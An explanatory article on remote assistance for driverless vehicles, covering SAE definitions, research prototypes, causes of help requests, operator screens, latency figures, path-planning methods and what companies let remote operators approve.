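# Remote assistance by manoeuvre: how people approve, reject and clear what automated vehicles propose, and identify what they cannot

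## Remote assistance and the idea of deciding by manoeuvre

Remote assistance is help that a person in a control centre gives to a driverless vehicle while the vehicle continues to drive itself. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a narrow street and a driverless shuttle has come to a halt behind it. The shuttle's software has found a way round, but the route crosses a solid line into the oncoming lane, which the software may not do without approval. The shuttle therefore sends the control centre camera images and a proposal to overtake. An operator, perhaps many kilometres away, looks at the images and approves or rejects the proposal. If the operator approves, the shuttle waits for a gap, steers itself round the van and returns to its lane. If the operator rejects the proposal, the shuttle stays where it is or sends another one.

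The operator here decides about a whole manoeuvre, a unit of driving such as "change lane left" or "overtake", and the vehicle handles the steering and braking. This only makes sense for a vehicle that can already drive without a person. Most of the vocabulary for such vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that people in the field usually cite as J3016.

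### A vehicle that can stop by itself

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Under SAE International's definition, that task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users, but not choosing the destination or departure time. Every ADS below Level 5, the highest on SAE's scale, works only within its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, times of day and traffic its makers designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle for use on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

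When something goes wrong, a Level 3 system may give a person several seconds' notice to take over, but a Level 4 system must handle the problem without that help. If a component fails or the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain, the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane.

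In principle, then, a Level 4 vehicle needs an operator to get past the van, but not to be safe. This takes much of the pressure off the operator, since a slow answer causes delay, whereas a remote driver's slow reaction could cause a collision. Delay can still be a safety problem, though, because a shuttle in a stable, stopped state in a live lane is an obstacle until somebody answers.

### Monitoring, assisting and driving

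SAE International defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information or advice" to a driverless vehicle whose automated driving system (ADS) has met a situation it cannot manage. "Event-driven" means that something on the road prompts the help, so the person does not have to follow the whole trip. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle comes upon unannounced road works and the remote person supplies a new path around them. In another, the vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the person sees through the vehicle's cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The ADS performs the complete driving task in both cases.

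In remote driving, a person at a distance performs some or all of that task in real time by steering, braking or accelerating, and has the authority to overrule the ADS. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently, and it has no entry for remote monitoring. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) defines remote monitoring as a person watching the vehicle with very limited means of intervening. That person might trigger emergency braking but could not help the vehicle continue its journey.

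The border between assisting and driving is less clear than these definitions suggest. SAE lists manoeuvre planning as a driving subtask, and a person who performs part of the driving task in real time is a remote driver, so an operator who picks "overtake" could count as driving. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) raise the same difficulty about objects in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*. Recognising and classifying objects is part of the driving task, all of which the ADS must perform, so strictly speaking a remote assistant cannot supply a classification. They still place systems that use such input with Levels 4 and 5, but acknowledge that it is unclear where these systems belong.

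According to SAE, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a certain stop sign does not become a remote driver, because the officer merely creates a condition that the ADS senses and takes into account. This suggests that an operator's approval can work in the same way, remaining advice as long as the ADS still has to find the gap, keep watching the road and hold back if a cyclist appears. If the ADS moved off on the operator's approval without making these checks, the operator's role would be much harder to call assistance.

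Another gap matters more for safety. In SAE's example, the road works lie inside the vehicle's operational design domain. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that a common plan is to call an operator exactly where that domain ends, a use that J3016 does not directly address. If the connection fails halfway through road works outside the domain, the ADS has to stop the vehicle in conditions it was not designed for. They propose to let vehicles operate with remote help only where a dedicated on-board system can still manoeuvre the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. For the shuttle, this would mean that approving the overtaking is acceptable only if the vehicle could finish or abandon it without the connection.

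### Where a manoeuvre sits in the driving task

SAE International's division of driving into three kinds of effort, borrowed from J. A. Michon's 1985 work, helps describe what the operator takes over. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go, and by which route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, which includes deciding whether and when to overtake or change lanes, and how fast to travel. Operational effort is making the split-second corrections to steering, brake and accelerator that keep a vehicle in its lane or take it round a sudden obstacle. Choosing the shuttle's route down this street is strategic, passing the van is tactical, and keeping clear of the van's wing mirror is operational.

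An operator who approves the overtaking therefore decides whether to pass, which is only part of the tactical decision. The ADS still decides when to pass and does all of the operational work. This division suits a mobile network. Majstorović and colleagues name latency, the delay between sending data and its arrival, among the chief difficulties of steering a vehicle remotely. A steering correction that arrives half a second late may be useless or harmful, while an equally late approval makes little difference to a vehicle that is standing still. The delay can matter if the scene has changed in the meantime, which is another reason for the ADS to keep checking.

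### From questioning robots to control centres

The idea of a machine that asks a person questions comes from mobile robotics. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) proposed that a robot should make requests of the human, and that its software should treat the human as an "imprecise, limited source of information", much like any other noisy component. Fong's 2001 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, also titled *Collaborative Control*, developed the idea into a dialogue-based interface and control architecture and tried it in several applications and a user study.

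In *Robot as Partner*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur explain the attraction with the example of a robot whose range sensors give conflicting readings about whether something is in the way. Without help, the robot can wait, perhaps indefinitely, take a detour that uses time and energy, or drive on and risk damage. If it can ask a person, a glance at a camera image may be enough to decide. Their *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* describes a test of this in an office, where they placed a cardboard cat in a robot's path. The robot stopped when its sonar registered an obstacle, then sent an image with the question "Can I drive through?" The person answered yes, and the robot drove on. SAE's example of the empty bag is the same case on a public road.

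Every question in that system had a priority and an expiry time, and the software discarded expired questions without showing them to the user. Each question also had a required accuracy, which the software compared with the user's rating. Driving through an obstacle required 50 out of 100, and switching off the safeguards after a stop for collision danger required 100. Novices were rated 30 and experts 100, though these ratings were assumed for each type of user rather than measured. Above all, the robot had to be able to keep itself safe, because the human might be unavailable or wrong. SAE later expected much the same of a Level 4 vehicle.

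Fong and colleagues also found problems that any control centre faces. In interviews with people who had helped a robot through a cluttered space, they found that different users could answer the same question quite differently, that questions without enough detail were hard to answer, and that users, especially experts, grew tired of answering. Such interviews can show that these problems exist, but not how often they would occur in a professional control room.

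Another line of work began with a driver inside the car. Winner and Hakuli (2006), in *Conduct-by-wire*, proposed replacing direct control by steering wheel and pedals with an interface for ordering manoeuvres and setting their parameters. The vehicle would turn these orders into motion, and the driver would remain responsible for driving.

The H-Mode project of NASA, the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Munich took horse riding as its model. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) describes a "tight rein", on which the driver guides the vehicle closely with a little assistance, and a "loose rein", on which the automation does most of the driving and the driver feels what it is about to do through a force-feedback stick. In a simulator test with ten people, Flemisch and colleagues made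 the automation fail in a curve. All five drivers on the loose rein kept the car on the road, though some swerved into the opposite lane first. The five drivers using full automation all left the road. The groups were tiny, and Flemisch and colleagues call the data preliminary. Still, a remote operator is in an even weaker position than the drivers using full automation, with no stick to feel and no view of the road until a request comes in, so remote assistance by manoeuvre has to start from a vehicle that can deal with its own failures.

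The German project Vorreiter, which began in 2016, combined these ideas. *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022) describes how the vehicle displays the manoeuvres currently possible, the driver starts one with a gesture on the steering wheel, and the automation executes it if it passes the automation's own safety and legal checks. The project also produced a set of eleven basic manoeuvres.

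The control-centre concept largely moves that driver's role to an office, as Herzberger, Wasser and Flemisch (2022) proposed in *Control Centers for Maneuver-Based Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles*. In their proposal, a vehicle that has reached a limit reports the cause and offers one or more possible manoeuvres. An operator selects, dismisses or approves, and the ADS executes the result. Unlike the driver in Vorreiter, who could ask for an overtaking manoeuvre at any time, the operator waits until the vehicle sends a request.

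Herzberger and colleagues' system model connects the operator, the vehicle and any passengers. Data from the vehicle's sensors go to the automation software and also feed a video stream to the control centre, where a screen shows the situation and the proposed manoeuvre. A separate audio and video link lets passengers reach the operator in an emergency. The control centre also has duties that SAE would not count as remote assistance, such as setting a new destination when a parked van blocks a shuttle stop. Herzberger and colleagues call the choice of the next manoeuvre "strategic", where SAE would call it tactical, but the division of work they have in mind is the same.

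The paper gives two main reasons for preferring assistance by manoeuvre to remote driving. Remote driving requires a large amount of data, which is a serious problem where network coverage is poor. And an operator who acts only as a fallback does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, which should leave time for other vehicles. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper presents a concept without a user test, and its prototype control centre was still to come. The saving in data especially needs measuring, because the operator still receives a video stream, although it no longer has to arrive with almost no delay for as long as the vehicle is moving.

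### The alternatives

Approving manoeuvres is one of several ways to divide the work between a person and an automated vehicle. Majstorović and colleagues sort the published concepts into six types, according to which part of the driving software the person replaces or helps. The table follows their survey but uses "collaborative planning" for what they call interactive path planning. The last row is an addition based on the control-centre proposal, which the survey does not list.

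| Concept | Who perceives | Who plans | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control (remote driving) | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Shared control (remote driving) | Operator and vehicle | Operator | Operator; vehicle can override |
| Trajectory guidance (remote driving) | Operator | Operator, including speed | Vehicle |
| Waypoint guidance (remote assistance) | Vehicle, with operator viewing | Operator sets points; vehicle plans the exact motion | Vehicle |
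| Collaborative planning (remote assistance) | Vehicle, with operator viewing | Vehicle computes paths; operator picks one | Vehicle |
| Perception modification (remote assistance) | Vehicle; operator corrects | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Manoeuvre approval (remote assistance) | Vehicle, with operator viewing | Vehicle proposes; operator decides | Vehicle |

The concepts towards the bottom of the table give the operator less to do but need more of the ADS to be working. A remote driver can drive back a vehicle whose perception software has failed. An operator who can only approve or reject depends on that software for every proposal, and if none of the proposals is good, can only reject them. This is why Majstorović and colleagues expect the concepts to coexist. They also assume that perception modification will burden the operator least, since the operator takes no part in planning or control,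 but they report no measurements of this.

An operator at this level makes three kinds of decision. The first is to approve or reject a proposed manoeuvre, or to choose among several, for instance at a bottleneck where the right of way is unclear and the shuttle could either go or wait. The second is to clear an exception to a traffic rule, such as crossing the solid line. The manoeuvre may be sound as driving and still need a person's permission, with whatever legal duties come with giving it. The third is to classify an object, as with the bag and the cardboard cat. The operator corrects the vehicle's picture of the road, and the ADS itself then determines that the way is free.

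One answer from an operator can include more than one of these decisions. The operator who clears the shuttle to pass the van has also judged, perhaps without noticing, that the van is parked. If the van is instead the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, the shuttle pulls into the oncoming lane beside a line of traffic and has no gap to return to.

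## What makes a vehicle ask, and what the operator sees

A shuttle behind a van may request help because it cannot determine whether the van is parked, or because it has determined that the van is parked and needs permission to cross the solid line to pass it. The street looks the same in both cases, so a list of causes is most useful to an operator if it groups requests by what the vehicle lacks, such as information or permission.

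### Five causes of requests

Tener and Lanir (2023), in *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 14 experts from car companies, start-ups and universities about where vehicles would need remote help. They sorted the answers into eight categories and counted the mentions of each:

- road obstacles (40)
- road infrastructure, such as signs, traffic lights and road works (35)
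- technical faults (32)
- weather (22)
- dealing with people, such as police officers and passengers (19)
- road surface (16)
- complex traffic (15)
- rules and regulations (11)

Their journal article *Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (2024) also draws on interviews with 14 experts. The counts reflect what the experts thought of, which may differ a good deal from how often vehicles request help. The categories describe what is on the road, so a stationary vehicle counts as an obstacle whether the software has failed to interpret it or is just not permitted to pass it. Sorting requests by what the vehicle lacks gives five causes, excluding technical faults and passengers' needs.

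Perception is uncertain when the vehicle cannot interpret what its sensors detect. For *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Tener and Lanir showed simulated scenes to 17 people, most of them experienced operators of unmanned ground vehicles, and asked what commands they would give. One scene showed an unobstructed street covered in tiles, and the most common suggestion was "continue". The newsletter Changing Lanes describes a subtler case, a construction zone where some cones have shifted or fallen over. Software could detect every cone correctly and still be unable to determine which lane is closed.

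A blocked path can be a problem even when the vehicle recognises the obstacle. Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, collected 105 scenarios from 13 safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, the site of an automated shuttle project. In one, rolls of carpet lie across the roadway. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an unusual road closure as a reason for Aurora's driverless trucks to seek human judgement. Interiano's document is one of several replies to questions that Senator Edward J. Markey put to seven American companies in February 2026.

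When the traffic lights at a junction fail, right of way becomes unclear. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, quotes the robotaxi company Waymo as saying that its vehicles can treat dark signals as four-way stops but may occasionally ask for a "confirmation check". Such requests surged during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

Sometimes a vehicle asks for help because a rule forbids the only way forward. In another of Tener and Lanir's simulated scenes, a fallen tree blocks a one-lane road with unpaved edges. The vehicle could drive around it, but leaving the asphalt would take it outside its operational design domain, so it needs a person's explicit permission. The manufacturer sets that limit, whereas the solid line on the shuttle's street is a limit set by traffic law. An operator should know which kind of limit they are lifting.

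The last cause is an unreachable destination. The Birmingham experts said that the arrival of a member of the royal family at the nearby airport can suspend all transport services. A shuttle affected by the suspension can still drive normally, but it needs a new destination or an instruction to wait.

These causes often occur together. Medojevic and colleagues grouped them under three broader headings, perception, manoeuvre and decision-making. Of their 105 scenarios, only 18 involved just one heading, while 59 combined two and 28 combined all three. Their experts manage ordinary traffic at a single site, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the overlap is hard to avoid because obstacles such as the carpet rolls have to be recognised before a vehicle can steer round them.

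Figures from working fleets are scarce, but Motional's reply to Markey gives some. In 2022, about 90% of the robotaxi company's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 about 6% did, after the company improved how its vehicles change lanes and avoid obstacles. Because these are shares, they do not show whether requests became rarer overall, but they suggest that any list of causes will soon be out of date.

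Some requests have little to do with driving. In its reply, Waymo mentions checking whether a vehicle is occupied or clean. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide vehicles through road works, cites an earlier catalogue that sorts situations into eight groups, including passenger interaction and technical malfunctions.

### From trigger to timeout

Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts what the vehicle and the operator each do when a vehicle needs help. They condensed the answers into twelve steps, from the vehicle recognising a problem to both sides disconnecting. The steps also cover remote driving, so the operator chooses a form of control, takes over and later hands back. Wolf and colleagues could not settle how these handovers should work. Approving a manoeuvre largely avoids this difficulty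 because the ADS keeps driving throughout.

A request for assistance starts when the software encounters a trigger, such as an object it cannot classify or a route it is not allowed to take. In the sequence the experts describe, the vehicle notifies the control centre while it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that brings it to a minimal risk condition. Motional's vehicles are typically stopped or moving very slowly during these exchanges. A Waymo vehicle keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits.

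The control centre then has to find a person to handle the request. Waymo's system matches each request with an available agent certified for that type of request, who afterwards returns to a common pool. The operator therefore usually hasn't seen the last few minutes of the trip and has to work out what is happening from whatever the vehicle sends.

Motional's vehicles send a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Operators at the robotaxi company Zoox can see what the ADS detects and what it plans to do. Nick and Deml's *Teleoperation for Highly Automated Vehicles* presents a test workstation with three displays. The first is a dashboard with a description of the problem, a satellite map, the speed limit and the quality of the sensor data. The second shows video of the view ahead, with the left and right mirrors in the corners. The third is an abstract map where the operator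 enters the answer.

The operator can approve the plan or, at Motional, suggest another, such as two successive lane changes to get past a congested pick-up area. After the vehicle receives the answer, the ADS checks its surroundings again before acting.

The vehicle must be able to act safely if nobody answers its request. Aurora requires that a missing reply not affect the truck's safety, and the truck would respond with a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. If Motional's operators cannot resolve a problem remotely, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it.

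An answer can also come too late. Fong's robot discarded expired questions, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, prevents its vehicles from executing expired commands. The company does not give the time limit. A good limit would depend on the question, because permission to pass a fallen tree stays sensible for much longer than permission to enter a busy junction.

### Asking without being stuck

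An ADS may request help even when it has not failed. Waymo's vehicles also do so in ambiguous situations where they could confidently proceed, which the company describes as a redundancy. According to Waymo, the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers.

This makes a raw count of requests a poor measure of how much a fleet depends on people. Waymo argues from this that the number is not material, but it would be informative to know how many requests the vehicle withdrew, how many an agent answered, and how many answers changed what the vehicle did. In his letter, Markey asked for the frequency of sessions and the proportion that altered the driving plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. Without such figures, "vast majority"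 is hard to interpret, because the few requests left over may be the ones in which a person's judgement matters most.

A vehicle that requests a second opinion early, while it can still move, may send the operator the same picture and question as a vehicle that is stuck. If the screen does not distinguish the two, the operator cannot know whether rejecting a proposal will leave passengers stranded or only make the vehicle choose its second-best option.

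### What the form of the question hides

An operator can answer a yes-or-no question quickly, but may not notice an assumption behind it, such as that a van is parked. The question also leaves out alternatives, such as waiting another minute. Asking "Is the van parked?" before asking for permission would make the assumption explicit, but the operator would then have two decisions to make.

A menu shows only the alternatives that somebody has put on it. Tener and Lanir's 2024 prototype displays the commands relevant to the cause the system has detected, lists those that study participants had suggested most often first, and puts the others behind a "More Commands" tab. This keeps the screen manageable, but if the vehicle misdiagnosed the cause, the menu would display the wrong commands and leave the right one behind the tab.

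The wording of commands also matters, because an operator who picks a vague one approves a manoeuvre without knowing what it is. When Tener and Lanir showed the design to seven of their original participants, five were reluctant to use "Continue" in the scene with the fallen tree, and one of them objected to it as a default. Another found "Progress slowly" unclear because it did not specify what the vehicle would do.

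An open question, such as "What should I do?", gives the operator the best chance of noticing something the vehicle has missed. But the operator does not learn from it what the vehicle has recognised, which options it has ruled out, or what it can do. The 17 participants, who answered openly, mentioned taking manual control 72 times, more than any other command, but that answer would be useless in a control centre without remote driving.

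A proposal that the operator can approve, reject or replace is a reasonable compromise, and both Motional and May Mobility let their operators suggest as well as approve. The proposal works best if it comes with the reason for the request. Tener and Lanir's participants considered this essential, and the prototype displays the reason in red at the top of the screen.

### What operators need on the screen

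To find out which information belongs on the screen, Wolf and colleagues reviewed more than 60 interfaces and extracted 57 types of information, from vehicle speed to oil temperature. Nine experts, each with at least a year's experience of teleoperation, then rated each type as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) for each phase of a request. Five of them, chosen at random, judged remote driving, and the other four judged remote assistance.

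They then built a clickable prototype for remote assistance and tested it online with 36 people, 32 of them men, with an average age of 26. The participants clicked points on the road to guide a vehicle through a series of photographs covering about 50 metres of an American neighbourhood. Afterwards they rated the prototype's 29 items. The table shows some of the average ratings for the phase in which the operator is helping.

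| Information | Four experts | 36 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Camera video | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Who is in control | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Which form of control is active | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| Vehicle's predicted path | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| Map | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Highlighted obstacles | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Latency | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Sound from outside | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Sideways and forward acceleration | 1.00 | 0.44 |

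All four experts considered the first four items necessary. They rated mileage, energy consumption, oil level and oil temperature at zero in every phase, and engine speed and a compass only slightly higher. They valued the map, the route and trip information more than the experts who judged remote driving did, which fits a job concerned with where the vehicle should go next.

The online participants cared less about latency and outside sound, but they were shown photographs, which have neither. Their ratings are better evidence about clutter. Four of them complained that the screen held too much information for the task, even after Wolf and colleagues had removed about half of the original list.

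The prototype had two versions, one with a constant display and one that showed fewer items while the vehicle drove itself. Participants finished faster with the changing display (an average of 65 seconds, against 77) and rated it more usable. However, everyone used it second, in the same scene, so practice may explain the improvement. A third of the participants noticed no difference between the two versions.

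The four experts rated an explanation from the automation at only 0.50 and a confidence score at 0.75, whereas Tener and Lanir's participants wanted the reason for the request clearly displayed. The task probably explains part of this difference. Wolf and colleagues' remote-assistance process centred on waypoint guidance, in which the operator works out the path and can manage without an account of the vehicle's reasoning. Someone who must approve the vehicle's own plan has more use for that account. The experts were also rating permanent displays, not messages that appear once with a request. With only four raters, however, one person changing a rating would move an average by at least a quarter of a point.

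A fixed list also leaves out what operators want to find out for themselves. Tener and Lanir's participants asked to zoom or switch cameras, for example to inspect the ground beside the fallen tree or to read a police officer's gestures. For an operator deciding whether to approve a manoeuvre, a closer look at the doubtful object may help more than several extra gauges.

### How old is the picture?

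Everything on the operator's screen is delayed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Markey's office collected figures from other companies as well.

| Company | Reported one-way latency |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| May Mobility | Usually 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
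| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back |

Aurora and Tesla supplied neither an average nor a worst case. The other figures cannot be ranked against each other, because a median, a usual range and a worst case measure different things. Motional's separate figures for each direction are still informative, because they show that the slower direction carries the pictures.

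Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts in a dangerous situation, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office also acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. The comparison with remote driving is weak because a remote assistant has to read the question and understand the scene before answering. A vehicle that needed an answer within half a second to avoid a crash could not get one from a person over any network. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including transmission, is "a matter of seconds".

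The time an operator spends deciding matters far more than the location of the control centre. Suppose an operator looks at the scene once, thinks for ten seconds and approves. At Waymo's median latencies, when the approval reaches the vehicle, the observation it is based on is about 10.3 seconds old if the centre is in the US and 10.5 seconds old if it is abroad. A cyclist riding at 18 kilometres per hour covers 50 metres while the operator is thinking and one metre in the extra 0.2 seconds.

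An operator who checks the live video again just before answering eliminates most of those ten seconds, and network delay then makes up a large part of what remains. Interruptions are a bigger worry than a steady delay of a quarter of a second, because a frozen image of an empty street looks just like live video of one. That is a good reason to keep the connection status on the screen, as the experts recommend.

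How much an old picture matters also depends on why the vehicle asked for help. A fallen tree will still be there ten seconds later, but the order of cars at a dark junction will have changed. Zoox says stale information would not lead its vehicles to act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk. This is plausible when a cyclist has ridden into the planned path, since the ADS can detect the cyclist. It is less reassuring when the change is in something the vehicle could not interpret in the first place, such as a police officer's signal. Markey's office raises the possibility that an outdated picture contributed when a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus after an operator's wrong answer, but offers no evidence that it did.

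## Approving, rejecting or choosing a proposed manoeuvre

Before a proposal reaches the operator, software has worked out where the vehicle could go, discarded most of the possibilities and often ranked the rest. An operator who knows how the software makes this selection can better judge the proposals on the screen and which options might be missing.

### From a blocked path to a short list

Herzberger and colleagues want proposals to follow from a layered description of the road. The software starts with fixed features, such as the type of road and the width of the lanes, then adds moving objects and the rules that apply. It then adds the conditions that must hold before the vehicle can carry out a given manoeuvre. For the shuttle behind the van, overtaking requires that the van is parked, that the oncoming lane stays free for long enough, that there is room to return, and that somebody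 has permitted the shuttle to cross the solid line. If only the permission is missing, the shuttle can propose to overtake, but the proposal should lapse if any of the other conditions no longer holds.

What a vehicle can propose also depends on its repertoire. The Vorreiter project settled on eleven basic manoeuvres:

- **Speed:** start moving, move faster, move slower, stop moving, emergency brake
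- **Direction:** change lane left, change lane right, turn left, turn right, U-turn
- **Passing:** overtake

Herzberger and colleagues prefer this short list to a very detailed one because people can easily tell the manoeuvres apart and use them to resolve a wide variety of situations. The manoeuvres also work with a steering wheel or other controls, on board or remotely. These arguments are sensible, but the paper does not test them. The list also omits reversing, which matters for a vehicle with nobody on board. A shuttle that has stopped close behind the van may have to back up before it can swing out.

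Proposals can come from the control centre as well as the vehicle. Waymo's *User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (2025), a European patent application, describes a vehicle that sends its candidate paths to the control centre when none meets its confidence threshold. A computer there removes those with low confidence or unsuitable manoeuvres. It may add others, which it finds by simulation or takes from earlier drives past the same spot, including drives by people. If no candidate is good enough, it alerts the operator. Because this is a patent application, it may not describe what Waymo uses.

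In the application's main example, a car has broken down in the middle of a junction. Path A goes round it, with 94% confidence and an estimated 15 minutes of extra travel. Path B turns into another street, with 98% confidence but an estimated 25 minutes. The operator can use these figures to weigh confidence against time, but not to judge whether the vehicle has understood the scene. The vehicle may have asked for help because it wrongly predicted that the broken-down car would drive on. Any confidence figure that depends on such a prediction is unreliable, so the operator should look at the broken-down car before comparing percentages.

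### Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning

The most detailed public account of how software produces a choice of paths comes from Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*. Earlier methods of this kind worked from sensor data without a destination, so their paths did not necessarily take the vehicle where it was going. Majstorović and Diermeyer's method plans towards a target, in six steps:

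1. The vehicle finds that it cannot continue within its operational design domain, suspends automated driving and contacts the control centre.
2. It temporarily adds the obstacles to its map and opens areas that it normally may not use, such as bus driveways, parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and the far side of a solid line.
3. A search through the enlarged area finds routes to the target and keeps the best ones, usually three.
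4. A second planner turns each route into a path that a car can physically follow, including tight manoeuvres in which the car has to turn with little sideways movement.
5. The vehicle sends the paths to the operator with a note of which limits each one would exceed. The screen highlights the cheapest path in green.
6. The operator selects a path. If the answer is valid, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise it searches again and sends new candidates, and it repeats this until it no longer needs help.

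"Cheapest" has an exact meaning here. The map consists of short road segments, and moving from segment *i* to segment *j* costs

*c(i,j) = w₁ · d(i,j) + w₂ / p(i)*

where *d* is the distance, *p* is a preference value for the segment, and the two weights *w* set the balance between them. Suppose a bus driveway has a preference of 5 and a pavement 3, with *w₁* = 1 and *w₂* = 60. Thirty metres of bus driveway, as a single segment, cost 30 + 60/5 = 42. Twenty-five metres of pavement cost 25 + 60/3 = 45, so the software prefers the longer route along the driveway. If the pavement is the only way through, it can still come out as the best route.

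Taken literally, the formula lets a second exception lower a path's cost, because the preference *p* is the sum of the values for all the exceptions that apply to a segment. If using the bus driveway also means crossing a solid line, which has a preference of 1, *p* rises to 6 and the cost falls from 42 to 40. A fixed penalty for each exception would solve this. Majstorović and Diermeyer mention the number of exceptions and closeness to obstacles as possible criteria, but the published formula includes neither. The green path therefore has the best balance of distance and preferred ground, but it is not necessarily the safest.

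Majstorović and Diermeyer offer the operator several candidates because a route that meets the planner's criteria may seem too risky or strange to a person. They usually stop at three because a longer list could overwhelm the operator. In one simulation, the software found two ways past an obstacle and ranked the one across a parking area first. In another, it found a single path that needed two exceptions, so the operator could only accept or reject it. They describe the test scenarios as relatively straightforward and leave studies with operators for later. The simulations are good evidence that software can produce usable candidates, but they did not test how well people choose among them.

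### A vocabulary of commands

Tener and Lanir asked which commands operators would want to give. In their 2023 study, the problems came from interviews with 14 experts, and the design team drew up 38 commands to deal with them. Some are manoeuvres, such as "Bypass from left / right". Others have little to do with steering, including "Ignore this sign", "Call a tow truck" and "Perform a software update".

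In *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, 17 participants suggested commands. They watched nine simulated scenes of 30 to 60 seconds each and heard a description of a tenth, a flat tyre. Tener and Lanir merged suggestions that meant the same thing, dropped those mentioned fewer than three times and sorted the rest into six groups.

| Group | Most frequent commands (mentions) |
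|---|---|
| Communication | Contact a third party (39), contact the passenger (38) |
| Route | Reroute (45), pull over (41), overtake or bypass (39) |
| Pace | Continue (51), progress slowly (19) |
| Other modes | Take manual control (72), change operating mode (12) |
| Operator's view | Zoom or switch cameras (16), switch views (4) |
| Position on the road | Keep to the right or left (10), follow orange or white lane markings (4) |

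Seventeen participants and ten scenarios give 170 possible answers, so "Continue" featured in at most 30% of them and manual control in at most 42%. The scenes ranged from a tiled street to a sick passenger, so low overall shares are unsurprising. Within a single scene, some commands were suggested by most participants and others by only a few. Participants agreed most strongly on the need to speak to the passenger, which 15 of the 17 considered essential. None of the eleven Vorreiter manoeuvres would help with that, so a control centre needs other tools alongside a short list of manoeuvres.

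The participants agreed less when seven of them returned to review a design based on the results. Three said that a U-turn made no sense at the fallen tree, because the road was one-way and the ground might be too muddy. Four were reluctant to use a U-turn when joining heavy traffic, because it would not get the vehicle through the junction. Two doubted "Gap Keep", which tells the vehicle to follow another at a set distance, because the vehicle ahead might be gone before the operator finished giving the command.

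Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, built a clickable prototype with 175 screens and tried it with 14 people, 12 of whom had extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely. The prototype suggested commands for three scenes: a police roadblock, a blocked road and a busy junction. All but one participant thought guiding a vehicle by such commands was realistic and desirable. One participant guessed that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten. On a usability scale from 1 (best) to 7, the prototype scored an average of 2.8, about the same as the benchmark from 21 other studies. Its worst score was 3.5, for the quality of its information.

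The clearest failure was at the busy junction, where five of the seven people in the earlier follow-up preferred to take manual control, as did several in the 2025 study. The two results are probably not independent, because one participant's explanation appears in almost the same words in both papers. The prototype may also have made the junction look harder than it was, since participants could not judge the speed of other vehicles from still images. But gaps in real traffic also open and close while the operator is choosing, so "go now" is often out of date by the time it reaches the vehicle. Approving "join when there is a gap" instead helps only if the ADS can recognise a suitable gap.

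Tener and Lanir also expect heavy rain to require manual driving. If a tyre is flat, the operator can tell the vehicle to pull over, and can speak to the passenger and request another vehicle, but somebody still has to change the wheel.

### What companies let operators decide

May Mobility comes closest to pure approval by manoeuvre. In its reply to Markey, the company says that its agents can only suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes, when a choice may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Otherwise the vehicle decides alone. The agents' role is clear, but its importance depends on where the company has set the limits of pre-approved behaviour, which it does not explain in the reply. Agents will approve a great many harmless manoeuvres if the limits are narrow, but will receive few requests, most of them difficult, if the limits are wide.

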